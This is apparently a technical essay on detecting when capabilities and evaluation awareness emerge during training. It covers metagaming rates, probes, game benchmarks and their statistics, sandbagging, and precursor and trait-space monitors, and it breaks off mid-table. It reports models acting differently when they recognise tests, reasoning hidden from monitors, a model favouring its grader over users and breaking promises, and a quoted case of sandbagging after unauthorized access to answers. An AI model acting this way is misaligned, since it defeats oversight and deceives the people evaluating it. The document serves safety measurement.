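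According to *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, Gemini models often treat an artificial test as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences, and don't recognize it as an alignment test. A judge would miss these cases if it looked for suspicion of an alignment test instead of any sign that the model finds the setting artificial.

Safety training moved the metagaming rate in different directions on different tests. Between the end of this run and the released o3, the rate went from 62.1 to 58.3 percent on an impossible coding task, from 23.5 to 54.5 percent on the test with the deployment rule, and from 54.9 to 2.7 percent on a test of falsifying records. A team using only one of these tests could have reported that metagaming was stable, had risen sharply or had nearly disappeared.

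### Three of eleven challenges

Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro are among the few published results for action. The model scored 3 out of 11 on situational awareness, with a 95 percent Wilson interval of about 10 to 57 percent.

That interval applies to similar challenges outside the test and assumes that these eleven are a random sample of them, but Google's researchers designed the eleven to fit a threat model. For the fixed set, the result is 3 of 11, and the only random error is prediction noise. That noise should be small with 50 attempts at each challenge, except on challenges the model can only just solve. Google counts a challenge as solved in its cybersecurity tests if any attempt succeeds. If the same rule applied here, each of the eight unsolved challenges could still have a success rate of up to 5.8 percent per attempt.

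The interval is probably too narrow for Google's decision, though, because that decision concerns settings outside the test and the interval doesn't account for blind spots the test's designers share. Google also didn't base its conclusion on this count alone. In its threat model, a model needs both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans to cause severe harm, and Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro lacked the necessary skills on both sets of challenges.

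The count of solved challenges is too coarse for monitoring a training run, because one more solved challenge moves the score by nine points and most checkpoints would show no change. The success rate on each challenge over its 50 attempts would change much earlier. Google's scores for individual challenges give some evidence of this. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the 2.5 models overall but improved notably on two challenges, which involve reading logs and approved directories. Google ran these tests on a similar, unreleased earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and expected the final model to perform about the same.

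It is also more than a year old. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page still listed a safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro, but Google has since published one for Gemini 4 Argon. The framework has also changed since Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro against two exploratory levels. In April 2026, Google turned the lower one into the current tracked level, with almost the same wording. The figure of 3 in 11 is useful as a worked example, but I wouldn't use it to estimate what a Gemini 4 model can do.

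### Does awareness grow smoothly with model size?

If evaluation awareness grew predictably with model size, a developer could test small models and forecast when a large one would cross a threshold. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) reported this pattern in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

Chaudhary and colleagues used linear probes, which read a model's internal activations instead of its answers. A probe is a direction in activation space, found by subtracting the average activations on deployment-like prompts from those on test-like prompts. A new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. They measured the probe's quality by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other, so 0.5 means guessing. They plotted AUROC's distance from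 0.5 at each model's best layer and found that it followed a power law.

Manek tested more sizes within each family and found something else:

| Family | AUROC at the best layer, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion) | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 |

With 200 prompts of each kind, these figures have a standard error of about 0.025. The drop from 3 to 7 billion parameters in Qwen is about three standard errors of the difference, so it is probably real for these prompts. The gap between the two largest Qwen models could easily be noise. The decline in Gemma is far too large to be chance, and the accuracy of the models' own answers also fell, from 77 percent to 51 percent.

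The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Chaudhary and colleagues tested Gemma 3 but excluded Qwen. They did so because Qwen's pattern was anomalous and others had reported that it had seen benchmark questions in training. But this removed a model family that doesn't fit the law, and the earlier reports concerned other benchmarks. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorized these prompts and found none, though they may have been exposed to writing about AI testing in general. The 2025 result also depended on the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each message begins. One model scored substantially higher with its default template than with two alternatives.

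A rise in probe AUROC with model size is also hard to interpret, because part of it may come from probes working better on larger models rather than from those models being more aware of tests. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) finds that, on one safety task, probe error falls steadily with model size in five families. Each doubling in size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 in Ministral-3. Taking the best layer adds a smaller bias, since larger models have more layers and so more chances for one to score well by luck.

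I find the case for a universal law weak. A developer could still fit a curve within its own model family, but that can fail too. In Manek's Qwen results, a curve fitted to only the three smallest models would have overestimated awareness in all three larger ones. None of this evidence describes how awareness changes during the training of a single model, which is what someone monitoring training needs to know.

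### When the reasoning is no longer visible

A verbalized rate counts only what the model writes down, and models increasingly need to write less. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In one of the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written reasoning. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Recognizing a test is probably much easier than solving a 40-minute math problem, so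 models may be able to do it without writing anything down.

If a model recognizes 20 percent of tests throughout training but the share of those it mentions falls from half to a tenth, the verbalized rate falls from 10 to 2 percent, and awareness appears to fade even though it hadn't changed. OpenAI faces this problem in interpreting its test for falsifying records, where the metagaming rate fell to 2.7 percent and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI is still working on ways to tell these explanations apart.

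Comparisons between models have the same problem. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 verbalized awareness at a rate of 10 to 15 percent, up from 1 to 3 percent in earlier models, but it also cites a later model, Mythos, that behaved as if it recognized a test with no sign of this in its reasoning. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports almost no verbalized awareness in most of the open models it surveys. It also finds that removing instructions to reflect on one's own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models, so the rate also depends on how models are prompted.

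Probes don't depend on what the model writes. For each of six models, Heidari and colleagues found a layer where a probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. In OLMo 3, the probe could already do this at the end of pretraining, and it improved with supervised fine-tuning. But the probe's scores barely predicted which responses would mention a test (the correlation was below 0.19 at every layer). The models may recognize tests without saying so, or the probe may be detecting a difference in style, because benchmark questions don't read like messages from users. If a probe can separate the prompts early in training, that is therefore weak evidence that the model knows it is being tested, though it is a reason to start testing behavior.

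The most direct check is to compare behavior in test-like and real-looking settings. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often when a task looked like an evaluation. They then resampled the reasoning until no detectable remark about testing remained. A judge reading that reasoning would have found no evaluation awareness in either of two models, but one still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in the test-like setting, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often.

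The researchers knew which behavior to compare in these models because they had trained it in. For an ordinary model, a team has to guess, and refusals of harmful requests are a natural choice. If the rates of that behavior are near 50 percent, the team needs about 800 independent responses in each setting to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 7-point gap, and about ten in each to have the same chance of detecting a 65-point gap.

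## Measuring the onset of strategic reasoning

Most tests of strategic reasoning are games, because a game has other players whose responses the model must anticipate. Games are less suited than question sets to finding when the ability first appears in training. They take longer to run, luck and the opponent affect the result, and the large game benchmarks compare released models instead of checkpoints from one training run.

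### Five kinds of test

In a matrix game, two players choose at the same time, and a table gives the payoffs for each combination of choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Matrix games take little compute to run because each player makes only one decision, but textbooks discuss the famous ones at length. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which uses such games to study AI safety risks, found that frontier models were very accurate at naming the type of game. A model may therefore choose well by recognizing the game rather than by reasoning about the other player.

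In a repeated game, a model can also respond to the other player's earlier moves. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models in 38 games, partly against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The nine frontier models played against each strategy only once per game, so the results don't directly measure how much a repeat would differ.

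Negotiation and hidden-information games are harder to solve from memory. Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and the data science site Kaggle, includes both kinds. In its bargaining game, two players divide books, hats and basketballs. Each player knows only their own value for each item, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. In Dark Hex, players try to connect two sides of a board but discover an opponent's stone only by trying to place their own in the same space.

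In the last kind of test, the model has to infer what another agent believes. A character puts an object somewhere and leaves, a second character moves it, and the model must predict where the first character will look for it. This tests only one part of strategic reasoning, since the model predicts somebody else's action but doesn't choose its own.

### What current benchmarks can distinguish

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest current benchmark, which is built on Game Arena and covers 39 released models, ten games and 147,015 matches. The benchmark rates models on the Elo scale, where a lead of d points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 35-point lead gives an expected score of 55 percent. The 95 percent intervals are about 14 points wide on average. The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, leads the next by 63 points (an expected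 score of 59 percent), but adjacent models in the middle of the table differ by at most 9 points, and their intervals often overlap.

Adding 16 models at that precision cost about $640,000 at public prices, or $40,000 each, so testing 100 checkpoints the same way would cost about $4 million.

Smaller benchmarks have much wider error bars. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) used 1,855 games across 28 pairings of models, and the typical standard error of its ratings was 40 Elo points. If the errors are independent, two models must differ by about 110 points for the difference to be statistically significant, which means the stronger model would win 65 percent of the time. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) ran 480 three-player matches across ten board games, so each of its 12 models played each game only 12 times. If a model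 wins 4 of its 12 matches in a game, which is average for three players, the 95 percent interval for its win rate is 14 to 61 percent.

None of these three benchmarks follows a language model through training. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) rates checkpoints, but only those of agents trained to play a single card game. Those agents can play 500 to 2,000 games per pair, while the two language models in the study played only 200 against each opponent because they move slowly.

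### Why games are noisier than questions

A win or loss carries no more information than a right or wrong answer. To tell a win rate of p₁ from one of p₀, the number of games needed is

n = [(z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Distinguishing a 55 percent win rate from 50 percent takes about 620 games, with a one-sided 5 percent error rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The same formula applies to questions, but a poker match on Game Arena has 100 hands and costs about $35, so 620 matches would cost roughly $22,000.

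Chance also makes checkpoints harder to compare on games than on a shared set of questions. Two checkpoints rarely play the same game, because the cards differ and the positions diverge after a few moves. Moving first can also be an advantage, as on Game Arena, where the first player won 61.6 percent of 2,424 games of Dark Hex. Plomecka and colleagues therefore have each pair play twice from the same random start, switching seats for the second game.

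Results also vary with the opponent. In *GT-HarmBench*, Claude 4.5 Opus was the best partner for 12 of the 15 models, and Grok 4.1 Fast was the worst for 14. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) argues that dependence on the opponent makes strategic tests inherently noisier than question answering, where about five repetitions stabilize the estimates considerably.

Playing many games against one opponent is statistically similar to attempting one question many times. If a checkpoint's win rate varies between opponents with a standard deviation of 15 points, its average win rate against five randomly chosen opponents has a standard error of at least 6.7 points, however many games it plays.

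Using the same panel of opponents throughout a run cancels much of this error when a team compares checkpoints. The opponents must stay frozen, though, because Elo ratings are relative. GPT-5.5's parameters didn't change, but its Game Arena rating fell from 311 to 284 as the pool grew from 23 models to 39 and the organizers retested some older models with updated software.

An overall rating can also obscure when a particular skill appeared. In the 23-model version, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal ratings (247 and 243), but Opus 5 beat Sol at every board game except chess, while Sol won 118 of their 200 poker matches. A team worried about deception under hidden information should set its threshold on games like poker.

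### Subtracting luck

In games with cards or dice, testers can estimate how lucky a player was and subtract it. The standard method, from *AIVAT* (2016), needs the probability p(a) of each possible chance event a and an estimate v(a) of how much the player can expect to win after it. If the event A happens and the player's result is X, the corrected result is

Y = X + Σ_a p(a)v(a) − v(A)

with one such correction for every chance event in the game.

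Suppose a hand depends on the last card, and the model has a 70 percent chance of winning 100 chips and otherwise gets nothing. With perfect estimates, the corrected result is 100 + 70 − 100 = 70 after a good card and 0 + 70 − 0 = 70 after a bad one, so it no longer depends on luck. With poor estimates, say 80 chips after a good card and 20 after a bad one, the average estimate is 62, and the corrected results are 100 + 62 − 80 = 82 and 0 + 62 − 20 = 42. Weighted by the chance of each card, they still average 70, and their standard deviation is 18 chips, compared with 46 without the correction. Poor estimates therefore make the correction less effective but don't bias it, provided the tester chooses them before seeing the card.

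AIVAT applies the same correction to the tested player's own random choices. It also averages over other hands the player could have held, since the opponent couldn't see the difference. In its original tests, it cut the standard deviation to about a third, so testers needed about a tenth as many games. Correcting for the player's choices and averaging over its possible hands both require the player's move probabilities, which are hard to calculate for a language model that reasons at length before moving. AIVAT also can't correct for an unusual choice of opponents.

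*AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) combines the correction with confidence sequences, which let testers check the results after every hand and stop once the interval is narrow enough. The value estimates can improve during the match, but only by using earlier hands. On 71,439 poker hands from 15 language-model setups, the correction reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. Estimating average winnings to within one big blind (the larger of poker's two forced bets) took a median of 74 times as many hands without the correction.

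The 74-fold saving comes with only an approximate guarantee. When the researchers resampled the corrected results, the false positive rate averaged 12.4 percent instead of the intended 5, perhaps because the method stops after so few hands. A stricter interval saved very little (median ratio 1.37). Its half-width after t hands is at least 4B log(2/α)/t, where B is the largest possible win or loss. With B at 200 big blinds and α at 5 percent, narrowing the half-width to one big blind takes about 2,950 hands, even if the results hardly vary. A team can use the approximate version to decide which checkpoints deserve more testing, but shouldn't treat its 95 percent confidence level as exact.

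### Belief questions at successive checkpoints

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 50 pretraining checkpoints of each size of OLMo 2 on 192 belief questions. The model passed a grammar test after 0.05 percent of its training data, but its score on false beliefs rose above chance only after 12.5 percent and kept fluctuating.

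The questions vary in whether the character saw the object move, and in whether the last sentence uses "thinks" or an action such as going to get the object. At the end of pretraining, accuracy was:

| Question | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, action | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, action | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
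| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

The 13-billion-parameter model scores well on false-belief questions that use the word "thinks", but on true-belief questions the same word lowers its score from 90 to 19 percent. The word apparently makes the model more likely to answer with the object's original location, whether or not the character saw the move. Its average score over all four rows is only 64 percent.

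*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) reports that this bias changed during training. Late in the first stage of pretraining, the same model suddenly improved on false-belief questions with an action and, at the same time, suddenly got worse on true-belief questions with "thinks". A growing preference for the original location would produce both changes. A team that tracked only false beliefs could mistake that preference for the onset of an ability, so teams should require good scores on both false-belief and true-belief questions.

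Kouwenhoven and colleagues also used a strict score, which counts an answer as correct only if the model gets both wordings right. This guards against a bias tied to one wording, but it delays the measured onset, as exact-match scoring does.

The error bars are also wider than they would be for 192 independent questions, because the questions are all variations on 12 stories. Each row of the table has 48 questions per model, so a score of 54 percent has a standard error of 7 points if the answers are independent and 14 if all versions of a story get the same result.

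### Long plans and late wins

When a plan fails if any step fails, wins can stay rare while individual decisions improve, just as exact-match scores on long answers can stay low while the parts improve. Win rate also depends nonlinearly on the gap in strength between the model and its opponent. Against a fixed opponent, a model rated 600 Elo points lower should win about 3 percent of the time, one rated 400 lower 9 percent, and one rated 200 lower 24 percent. In 20 games, the first model would more often than not win none, and a 200-point improvement would be easy to miss.

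One remedy is to test the model against opponents of increasing strength. *LLM CHESS* (2025) starts with an opponent that moves at random and continues with a chess engine at several skill levels. It also estimates the model's winning chances after each move and averages them over the game, so a checkpoint that holds a good position for 30 moves and then blunders gets some credit for the first 30. Because the moves in one game are correlated, the error bar should treat each game as one cluster.

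The rules for invalid moves can make a model that has only learned the format appear to have begun reasoning strategically. In *LLM CHESS*, a model forfeits the game if it fails three times in one turn to choose a valid action. If its attempts are independent and 80 percent are valid, it will forfeit 38 percent of 60-turn games. If 90 percent are valid, it will forfeit only 6 percent. Its win rate could therefore rise sharply between checkpoints with those two rates, so a team should report forfeits separately.

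### Strategy and motive in an o3 training run

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, compared four checkpoints from the o3 training run in which OpenAI had seen metagaming increase. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to pursue high scores from its grader, the program that evaluates its answers, at the expense of users or developers. Ordinary tests can't show this when the behavior that scores highest is also what users and developers want.

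The researchers therefore gave copies of each checkpoint opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the grader's preference matters more to the model than the users' preference, each copy should use the style its documents say the grader prefers. Testing three style choices and six pairs of authorities, with the preferences assigned both ways, took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

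Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Behavior changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

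A second experiment used honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep its word or break it to finish a task. The rates of broken promises were:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference grew by 62 points, with a 95 percent interval of about ±9, based on about 300 responses per rate. The interval accounts only for the sampling of responses, not for variation between repeated fine-tunings or between training runs, and the study has only one training run.

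Choosing an action because of how a grader will judge it counts as strategic reasoning here. Some of the late checkpoint's written reasoning does this explicitly, so the result is good evidence that the late checkpoint could reason this way in simple tasks. It is much weaker evidence about when the ability appeared, because the early checkpoint may have been able to predict the grader's judgment but given it less weight, or it may have failed to recall the documents during the task.

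The experiment more directly measures motive, in the limited sense of whose preferences guide the model's choices. The grader's preferences guided those choices more as training went on, but the experiment can't show whether the model wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. To date the onset of strategic reasoning, a team would need another test at the same checkpoints, in which the model has an openly stated goal and can reach it only by predicting the grader correctly.

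### A narrow interval around the wrong value

Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model might only mean that the setup was poor. Weak elicitation lowers scores, as sandbagging does. The researchers also cite a case of sandbagging from Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos, where the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

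When a test understates a model's ability, more testing can make the error worse. Suppose a checkpoint could win 60 percent of its games but wins only 45 percent in the test, because of a poor prompt or deliberate losses. The threshold is 50 percent, and the team uses the absence rule, under which it raises the alarm unless the test shows that the model is below the threshold.

| Games | 95% interval around a score of 45 | Chance of an alarm |
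|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 to 55 | 74% |
| 400 | 40 to 50 | 36% |
| 1,600 | 43 to 47 | 1% |

With 100 games, the wide error bar usually triggers the alarm. With 1,600, the team will almost certainly conclude that the capability is absent.

To avoid this, the team can add an allowance for hidden ability to the upper end of the interval. If it thinks the gap could be as large as 15 points, it should raise the alarm whenever the original upper end exceeds 35. Playing more games narrows the interval but doesn't change the allowance, so a model that really can win only 40 percent of its games will keep setting off false alarms. The team can reduce the allowance only by learning more about the gap, for example by fine-tuning a few checkpoints on similar games to see how much their scores improve.

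A score well below chance can show that a model isn't guessing. On 100 questions with two options, guessing gives 35 or fewer correct answers only about 0.2 percent of the time. But a model can score this low without intending to. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model got 4 percent on one group of false-belief questions, probably because it named the object's current location.

The gap between a model's ability and its measured score may also change during training. A model can't underperform strategically until it can reason about the test, so the gap may open just as the capability approaches the threshold. If ability rises by one point per checkpoint and the gap widens at the same rate, the measured score stays flat, and neither CUSUM nor a longer series of checkpoints will detect the rise. Comparing two runs won't cancel out the gap either if one model starts to underperform earlier than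 the other.

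## Using earlier signals to gain warning time

Some capabilities depend on a component that forms earlier in training. If a team can measure that component, called a precursor, it can give a warning when the precursor appears and use the lead time to offset the delay that noise adds to an ordinary test. The precursor's score may also be less noisy, because reading a model's activations doesn't involve sampling answers. But the team has to know how long before the capability the precursor appears, and how often it appears in runs where the capability never follows.

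### A precursor with a known mechanism

The best-tested example is induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and A appears again, the model predicts B. In small models this takes two attention heads in successive layers. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each token's internal representation, so the representation of B records that it followed A. An induction head in a later layer then finds B and copies it. In one experiment described by Barez and colleagues, researchers built the previous-token step into the architecture. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned to use it sooner.

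Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the training seed. Howe defined the onset of induction as when a model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations. A nat is a unit of loss, and an advantage of 2 nats means giving the correct token about seven times the probability. The alarm went off when a first-layer head's previous-token score, which measures its attention to the preceding token, reached 0.10.

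Onsets ranged from step 5,650 to step 7,400. The rank correlation between alarm and onset was 0.977 (95 percent interval, 0.911 to 0.995), so runs with earlier alarms almost always had earlier onsets. The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15 percent of the time to onset. An alarm based on training loss had the same rank correlation, but even with the best loss level chosen in hindsight, its median lead was 50 steps, and in the worst case it came 25 steps after onset. Howe recommends always reporting the correlation and the lead time together, because an alarm that goes off just as the capability appears will rank the runs perfectly but give no warning.

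A precursor that appears 975 steps before the capability helps only if the team tests often. If checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart, both would first show up at the same checkpoint in about four runs out of five.

### From an alarm to a dated forecast

To forecast the onset from the alarm, Howe added 975 steps to the alarm time and measured the errors on 15 of the runs. Howe then used split-conformal prediction, which sets the width of the interval from these errors. With 15 runs, the standard rule for a 90 percent interval uses the largest error. The resulting intervals were about 300 steps wide and contained the onset in all 15 remaining runs, though this result is still compatible with a true coverage of only 82 percent.

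A team that had seen the 30 onsets could predict the next one to within about 900 steps from the recipe alone, without looking inside the model. Using the precursor as well narrows this to 150 steps.

Howe then fixed the rule in writing and tested it once on each of two new configurations. In the first, which had a wider model and less repetition in the training text, the intervals contained the onset in all 10 runs. In the second, which had a different artificial language, they contained it in 9 of 10. The rule raised no false alarms in six further runs in which induction couldn't develop.

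The fixed offset failed when the pace of training changed. Halving the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) multiplied the gap between precursor and capability by 2.27, to roughly 2,200 steps, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a fairly stable fraction of the time to onset, with a median of 0.843 and a range of 0.739 to 0.898. A new rule predicted onset at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step, and it was correct in all five runs at a previously untested learning rate.

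The new rule still works when the pace changes because it is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives an interval from about 6,100 to 7,500, nearly as wide as the full range of onsets in the original 30 runs. Five successes out of five are also weak evidence, since the true coverage could be as low as 55 percent.

### Runs in which the capability can't form

Lead times mean little without a false alarm rate, because a rule that raises the alarm at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead time. A forecast is supposed to come before the capability crosses the threshold, so an alarm is false if the capability never arrives, not merely because it is early. To measure the false alarm rate, a team therefore needs runs in which the capability never arrives.

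In Howe's scoring method, each run can raise one alarm. The lead time is the onset step minus the alarm step, and an alarm after the onset scores zero. The false alarm rate is the share of negative runs (runs without the capability) that raise an alarm. It is better to build negative runs so that the capability can't form, because if a run merely stopped too soon, the capability might have appeared with more training and the alarm would have been correct.

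The first set had 15 such runs. Ten used the same language with all repetition removed, so the models had nothing to learn induction from. The other five used models with only one layer. None of the 15 raised an alarm. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition, but its score never exceeded 0.061. In that language the next token depended only on the current one, so a model gained nothing by attending to the previous token.

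For a harder test, Howe designed a second language in which the previous token also helps to predict the next one, so a previous-token head is useful whether or not induction develops. In ten runs where induction couldn't form, the simple rule raised a false alarm every time, between steps 650 and 4,400. A combined rule, fixed in advance, also required a small early improvement in copying at the same evaluation, and it raised no false alarms in those runs. In ten ordinary runs in the same language, the combined rule ranked the onsets in the correct order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

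The early improvement in copying was not a useful warning by itself. In the original 30 runs, its timing had almost no correlation with the onset (−0.03), and in the second language it sometimes raised false alarms. It was useful in combination because it showed that the model was starting to use the previous-token head for copying.

With no false alarms in ten runs, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate is 26 percent. Across all 33 negative runs in the study, the bound for the combined rule is about 9 percent, but only if the different kinds of run are comparable. Howe aims for a rate of at most 5 percent and requires at least five negative runs on each side of any split between fitting and testing. Five runs are far too few to check that rate, because a team would need 59 negative runs without an alarm to be 95 percent confident that it is below 5 percent.

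Earlier experiments in the same study used 466 runs with grokking, the late jump from memorization to general solutions, and included altered runs in which the jump came much earlier or later. A forecaster that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps in ordinary runs and none in the altered ones. It had kept false alarms low partly by tracking the overall size of the parameters, which the alterations changed. A simpler measure of what the network had learned still gave warning in the altered runs, but was more prone to false alarms. A monitor calibrated on ordinary runs may therefore fail when a team tries to delay a capability and wants to measure the delay.

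Another signal from these experiments mostly detected the alteration itself. It had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on new runs.

### Accurate monitoring without warning

An internal signal can be very accurate and still give no warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests such a signal on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations.

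They worked with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found seven directions in each model's activations that correspond to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activations had moved along each direction. They then used a statistical model to convert the seven measurements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers, and called a checkpoint dangerous if the rate was above 6 percent.

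On fine-tuning data held out from calibration, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. But it raised the alarm before the behavior appeared in four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in four, so the median warning time was zero.

Such a monitor can still save money, because a team can run it at every checkpoint and reserve the expensive behavioral tests for those it flags. But it may need recalibration for a new model. Nghiem and colleagues applied the same kind of monitor to two 14-billion-parameter models without recalibrating it. It worked well on Phi-4 but missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model. After they recalibrated it on the Qwen model, it missed 16 percent.

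### Forecasts from the recipe

A team can also forecast an onset before training starts. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with different batch sizes B (text sequences per update) and context lengths C (tokens per sequence), and fitted an equation for the number of updates U before induction heads form:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

For a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch reduces updates by 23 percent but increases tokens by 55 percent. Model size made no significant difference. For models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and observed onsets was 0.986. But tokens per update ranged from about 500 to 2 million, and over such a wide range, even a correlation this high allows large errors for any one training recipe.

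The equation gives one date for each recipe, so it can't show which of two runs that differ only in their seeds will cross the threshold first. Baherwani and colleagues found that small models trained with some seeds never learn a skill. The equation also has no term for the learning rate, which strongly affected the timing in Howe's runs.

Aoyama and colleagues also studied whether induction heads form at all. In text generated from real word-pair statistics, this depended on how often the first token of an earlier pair reappeared and how reliably the same second token followed it. By their fitted boundary, for induction heads to form, the second token has to follow about 37 percent of the time if such reappearances make up 10 percent of tokens, and about 89 percent of the time if they make up only 1 percent. A team that knew such conditions could design training data on which a capability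 shouldn't form, to produce the negative runs that a precursor test needs.

### Revealing a capability by fine-tuning weaker models

For most capabilities, nobody knows the mechanism. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, propose a method that doesn't require knowing it. They take a checkpoint that still performs at the guessing level on a task and fine-tune it on examples of that task. Fine-tuned models start to improve at a higher pretraining loss, when they are weaker, than models that only see examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning data, even weaker models start to improve.

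They model the score of a checkpoint with pretraining loss L, after fine-tuning on D examples, as

score = floor + A × max(E(D) − L, 0), where E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

Here E(D) is the loss at which improvement begins, and A, k, a and C are constants to fit (C is not the context length from the previous equation). They fit the curve to fine-tuned checkpoints, then reduce D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which the capability should appear without fine-tuning.

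They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and compared its predictions with the performance of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the actual point. By leaving out the later checkpoints, they measured how early the forecast would have worked:

| Task | Compute at onset, relative to the most advanced model used for the forecast |
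|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school math) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

If the same ratios held within a single run, a team could use checkpoints up to about step 23,000 in the best case, or step 53,000 in the worst, to forecast an onset at step 100,000. That would give far more warning than Howe's precursor did.

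But the tolerance of 0.1 nats is generous. In a separate forecast for the APPS programming test, Snell and colleagues estimated that Llama 2 models would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, where the loss would be 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. At that rate, a difference of 0.1 nats corresponds to a nearly threefold difference in model size. They couldn't check the APPS forecast because no such model existed. Larger models were already known to succeed on all four of the main tasks, so they also had no negative cases and couldn't measure the method's false alarm rate.

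Snell and colleagues tested the method on two series of OpenLLaMA models that differed only in their training data. It correctly predicted which series would begin to improve on MMLU first, which is encouraging for research on delaying capabilities. They measured the loss of both series on the same outside text so that the two could be compared.

### Signals that require no known mechanism

Developmental measures are meant to detect large reorganizations inside a model, whatever their cause. The best known is the local learning coefficient, which measures how many ways a model's parameters can change slightly without making its predictions worse. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

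For example, suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and its loss is x² + y². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is instead x², y can change freely. The settings then form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 0.5. A lower λ therefore means a simpler solution, in that fewer parameters have to be exactly right.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with 3 million parameters. They divided the run into stages wherever the curve flattened, then looked for changes in each stage:

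| Steps | What changed |
|---|---|
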